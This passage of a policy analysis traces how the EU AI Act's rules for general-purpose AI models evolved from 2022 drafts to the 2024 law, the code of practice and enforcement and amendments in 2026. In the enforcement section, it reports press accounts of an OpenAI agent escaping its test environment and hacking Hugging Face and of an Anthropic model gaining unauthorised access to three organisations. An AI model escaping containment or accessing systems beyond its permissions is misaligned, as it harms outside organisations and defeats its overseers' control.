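Schyns acknowledges that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish what happened, but thinks the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". In her view, the Council decided "to kick the can down the road" for at least a year and a half. Corporate Europe Observatory repeated the charge in *Byte by byte* (2023), saying that the Council left the hard questions to the Commission after an intense push by the industry.

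This description of the text is largely fair. Although the Council did not decide what developers would have to do about risks or data, it did decide that they would have duties, the question the industry had fought over hardest. Schyns goes too far in calling the outcome the "desired results" of a lobbying blitz, because the companies had asked for no chapter or for much narrower duties.

The Council explained that the requirements needed tailoring and that member states wanted the final say over them. The first reason resembles what Google and the US government had argued, so lobbyists may have persuaded the member states, or the member states may have noticed the same problem themselves. The second reason probably came more from the governments that had opposed the chapter in May. Either way, developers gained time and another chance to lobby.

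## From the Council's chapter to the final rules, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the general approach. Coreper had already settled the text on 18 November, so Title IA was not a response to it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised EU legislators. The Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so it could still respond to ChatGPT.

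In 2022 the dispute was mostly about which company should do the compliance work for a product such as a hiring tool. Then millions of people began using a general-purpose system directly, and many of the risks had little to do with the law's list of high-risk uses. Gstrein and colleagues mention lawyers who cited invented cases in court, large-scale phishing, ransomware, and the concentration of power in a few developers. Title IA would have done little about these, because it only required developers to consider possible high-risk uses.

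### The Parliament's Article 28b

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its new Article 28b covered foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The article applied to a model before anyone had built it into a system, and whether or not it might have a high-risk use.

The Parliament also wrote the duties into the law itself. A developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document the risks it could not remove. It would also have had to examine its data sources for bias, test the model throughout development, run a quality management system, register the model and give downstream providers usable documentation. Developers of generative models would have had to add safeguards against illegal output and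 publish a summary of their copyrighted training data.

The developer in the hiring example would therefore have had to look for bias in its training data before release, without waiting for an implementing act. In an article that Gstrein and colleagues cite, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, explained that the Parliament wanted to look at the whole value chain and deal with problems such as language bias early, whatever the final application.

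The Parliament's Article 28b had no size threshold and no exemption for small or open-source developers, so a start-up with a modest model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Some of its standards were also vague. For example, the Parliament asked for "appropriate" levels of predictability and interpretability, but there was no agreed way to measure either.

### The objections of November 2023

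Trilogues began after the June vote, and Spain took over the Council presidency in July. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct. Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards, standard descriptions of a model's abilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. Gstrein and colleagues also count Spain among the governments that challenged the Parliament, although Spain had to draft the compromise as holder of the presidency.

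France's position had changed greatly since May 2022, when it proposed applying high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems. One likely reason is that it now had its own developer to protect, Mistral, which was founded in Paris in April 2023. Germany also had a developer, Aleph Alpha.

### The compromise of 28 November 2023

On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent Coreper a text that merged the two approaches. In its note, marked LIMITE, the presidency wrote that Title IA and Article 28b focused on different parts of the value chain but seemed "motivated by the same concerns and objectives".

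The presidency largely followed the Parliament. It regulated the model, now called a general-purpose AI model, and listed the duties in the law. Every provider would have to evaluate its model, keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and make AI-generated output detectable.

Providers of models with systemic risk would have further duties. The presidency presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A model could also qualify through its reach, which the presidency presumed to be significant once the model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting either condition, but could argue that its model was an exception. It would then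 have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

France, Germany and Italy got the codes of practice they wanted, but the compromise backed them with legal duties. A provider could show compliance by following a code that the Commission had approved. A provider that didn't follow the code had to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. The presidency described the obligations as "very limited", presumably to reassure the three governments.

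One clause, provisionally called Article Z, kept the mechanism of Title IA. Providers of general-purpose systems meant for integration into high-risk systems would have to give downstream providers the information they needed. If people could use a general-purpose system directly for at least one high-risk purpose, its provider would have to name the possible high-risk uses and meet adapted high-risk requirements. The Commission would again adapt these requirements through implementing acts. The 18-month deadline reappeared in square brackets, a sign that it was not yet settled.

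Article Z was narrower than Title IA because a developer whose system served only as a component had to provide only information. But it was stricter about excluding high-risk uses. Under a footnote, a provider that wanted to exclude them would have to supply technical means of preventing them, such as refusing certain prompts, whereas Article 4c had required only a good-faith statement and action against known misuse.

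### The agreement and the final law

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council's timeline. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689.

Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) keeps the structure of the November compromise but changes the details. The threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities fell to 10^25 operations, a large change in practice because the research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25. The number of business users became one of several criteria that the Commission weighs when it designates a model itself. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to carry out model evaluations, and the duty to mark AI-generated output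 moved to the providers of AI systems. The final text also dropped Article Z, including the implementing act on high-risk requirements.

| | Title IA (Council, December 2022) | Article 28b (Parliament, June 2023) | Final law (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | General-purpose AI systems | Foundation models | General-purpose AI models |
| Trigger | Possible use as a high-risk system or a component of one | Making the model available in the EU | Placing the model on the EU market; further duties if it has systemic risk |
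| Duties | Adapted high-risk requirements, self-assessment, registration, cooperation | Risk reduction, data governance, testing, documentation, registration | Documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy, training summary; for systemic risk also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Who fills in the detail | Commission, by implementing act with a vote by member states | Mostly the law itself, then technical standards | Codes of practice and standards; Commission, by delegated act, for thresholds |
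| Exemption | Small and medium-sized firms; providers that exclude all high-risk uses in good faith | None for small or open-source developers | Open-source models without systemic risk, from most documentation duties |
| Enforcer | National authorities | National authorities, with an EU AI Office to coordinate | Commission, through its AI Office |

The last row shows that the member states gave up much of the control they had wanted in 2022. Under the final law, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V and can change the compute threshold by delegated act.

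### What survived from Title IA

The duty to help downstream companies survived best. Under Article 53, model providers must give these companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with their own obligations. The information includes the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. The maker of the hiring tool can therefore ask about the data, as it could have under Title IA. Recital 85 repeats the Council's wording that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate with providers of high-risk systems, and gives the same reason, a fair sharing of responsibilities.

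Article 25 contains other pieces of the Council's chapter. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate with that company, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception resembles the one in Article 4c but is easier to claim, because Article 25 has no good-faith test and no duty to act on misuse. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what help they will give. Czech industry had suggested a narrower version of this requirement in 2022.

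Article 75 keeps a small part of Article Z. National authorities must work with the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose system if people can use it directly for at least one high-risk purpose and the authorities have sufficient reason to think that it breaks the rules.

The legislators dropped the central idea of Title IA, that a developer should meet high-risk requirements because someone might put its system to a high-risk use. They also dropped Title IA's CE marking, self-assessment and exemption for small developers. As a result, Chapter V does not specifically require a developer to test whether its model scores women's job applications lower than men's. A provider of a model with systemic risk must consider serious effects on fundamental rights, but this covers widespread discrimination only if it qualifies as a systemic risk. A customer that builds a tool on the model must deal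 with bias in that tool, using whatever documentation it has received.

### The code of practice and the first year of duties

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk.

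Signing the code has less legal effect than the Spanish presidency had planned. Under the November compromise, an approved code would have created a presumption of conformity. In the final law, only harmonised standards do. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

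The duties for model providers applied from 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market had until 2 August 2027 to comply. Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become model providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The company with the hiring tool could fine-tune a large model using far less compute than that.

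### Enforcement from August 2026

For a year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques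 de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The AI Office also opened a channel for downstream providers to report problems, such as a model developer withholding documentation from the maker of a hiring tool.

The requests followed several security incidents. Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures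 insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers such cases. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a model that escapes during testing may not have reached the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the "development" of their models, a word missing from the November 2023 compromise. The Commission therefore has a good argument that the law applies if the model was already on the market when the incident happened, and a much weaker one if it was not.

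The Commission has shown no such doubt in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently only asked questions.

### The 2026 amendments and the return of possible use

The rules for high-risk systems have taken much longer. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported on 9 July that the Council had given final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The package postponed the rules for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was the lack of technical standards. The European Parliament notes that the standards bodies missed their deadline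 in April 2025 and a second deadline that August.

The amendments also clarify who supervises a system when the same company develops both the system and its underlying model. The 2024 law had already given the AI Office powers over such systems, but in April the Council of the EU (2026) still listed the division of powers between the Office and national authorities as unresolved. The AI Office now supervises these systems, except in areas including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, according to a Council statement republished as the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. It would generally supervise ChatGPT, for example, while a national authority would supervise another company's hiring tool built on an OpenAI model.

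Whether ChatGPT itself counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, a concept that had caused trouble since 2021. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, dated 19 May 2026, proposes that if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promotes them.

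For providers that do not restrict the use of their systems, the draft guidelines bring back much of Title IA by interpretation, because possible high-risk uses are again taken into account. The guidelines are stricter than Title IA in one way, since these providers would have to meet the ordinary high-risk requirements, with no implementing act to adapt them.

Large model providers object that almost every general-purpose model would become high-risk. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's advisory forum on the AI Act, calls this a straw man because providers can avoid the classification by genuinely limiting high-risk uses. Developers already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they cannot claim to be unable to constrain the models.

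The providers have a point about the starting position, since they market most chatbots as useful for nearly everything. But the draft concerns systems, does not change the separate rules for models, and offers a way out. The comparison with bombs is less convincing because a chatbot can refuse a dangerous recipe fairly easily, but may struggle to tell an employer ranking applicants from an applicant who wants to know how her CV compares. The draft may not require chatbots to make that distinction anyway, as it calls for clear and coherent limits in the provider's materials and does not mention technical barriers.

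The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have done so.

### A hypothetical timetable for Title IA

If the Council's chapter had become law unchanged on 1 August 2024, the day the actual AI Act entered into force, the Commission would have had 18 months, until 1 February 2026, to adopt the implementing act. Developers would probably not have had to comply until later.

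The Commission might well have missed the hypothetical deadline of 1 February 2026 for the implementing act. The final law required it to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it produced only a draft, in May. The implementing act would have been harder to write because it had to adapt requirements for which the technical standards were not ready, and it also needed a vote by the member states. By 1 February 2026, providers of new general-purpose models had already been subject to the final law's duties for six months, although the Commission could not yet fine them.
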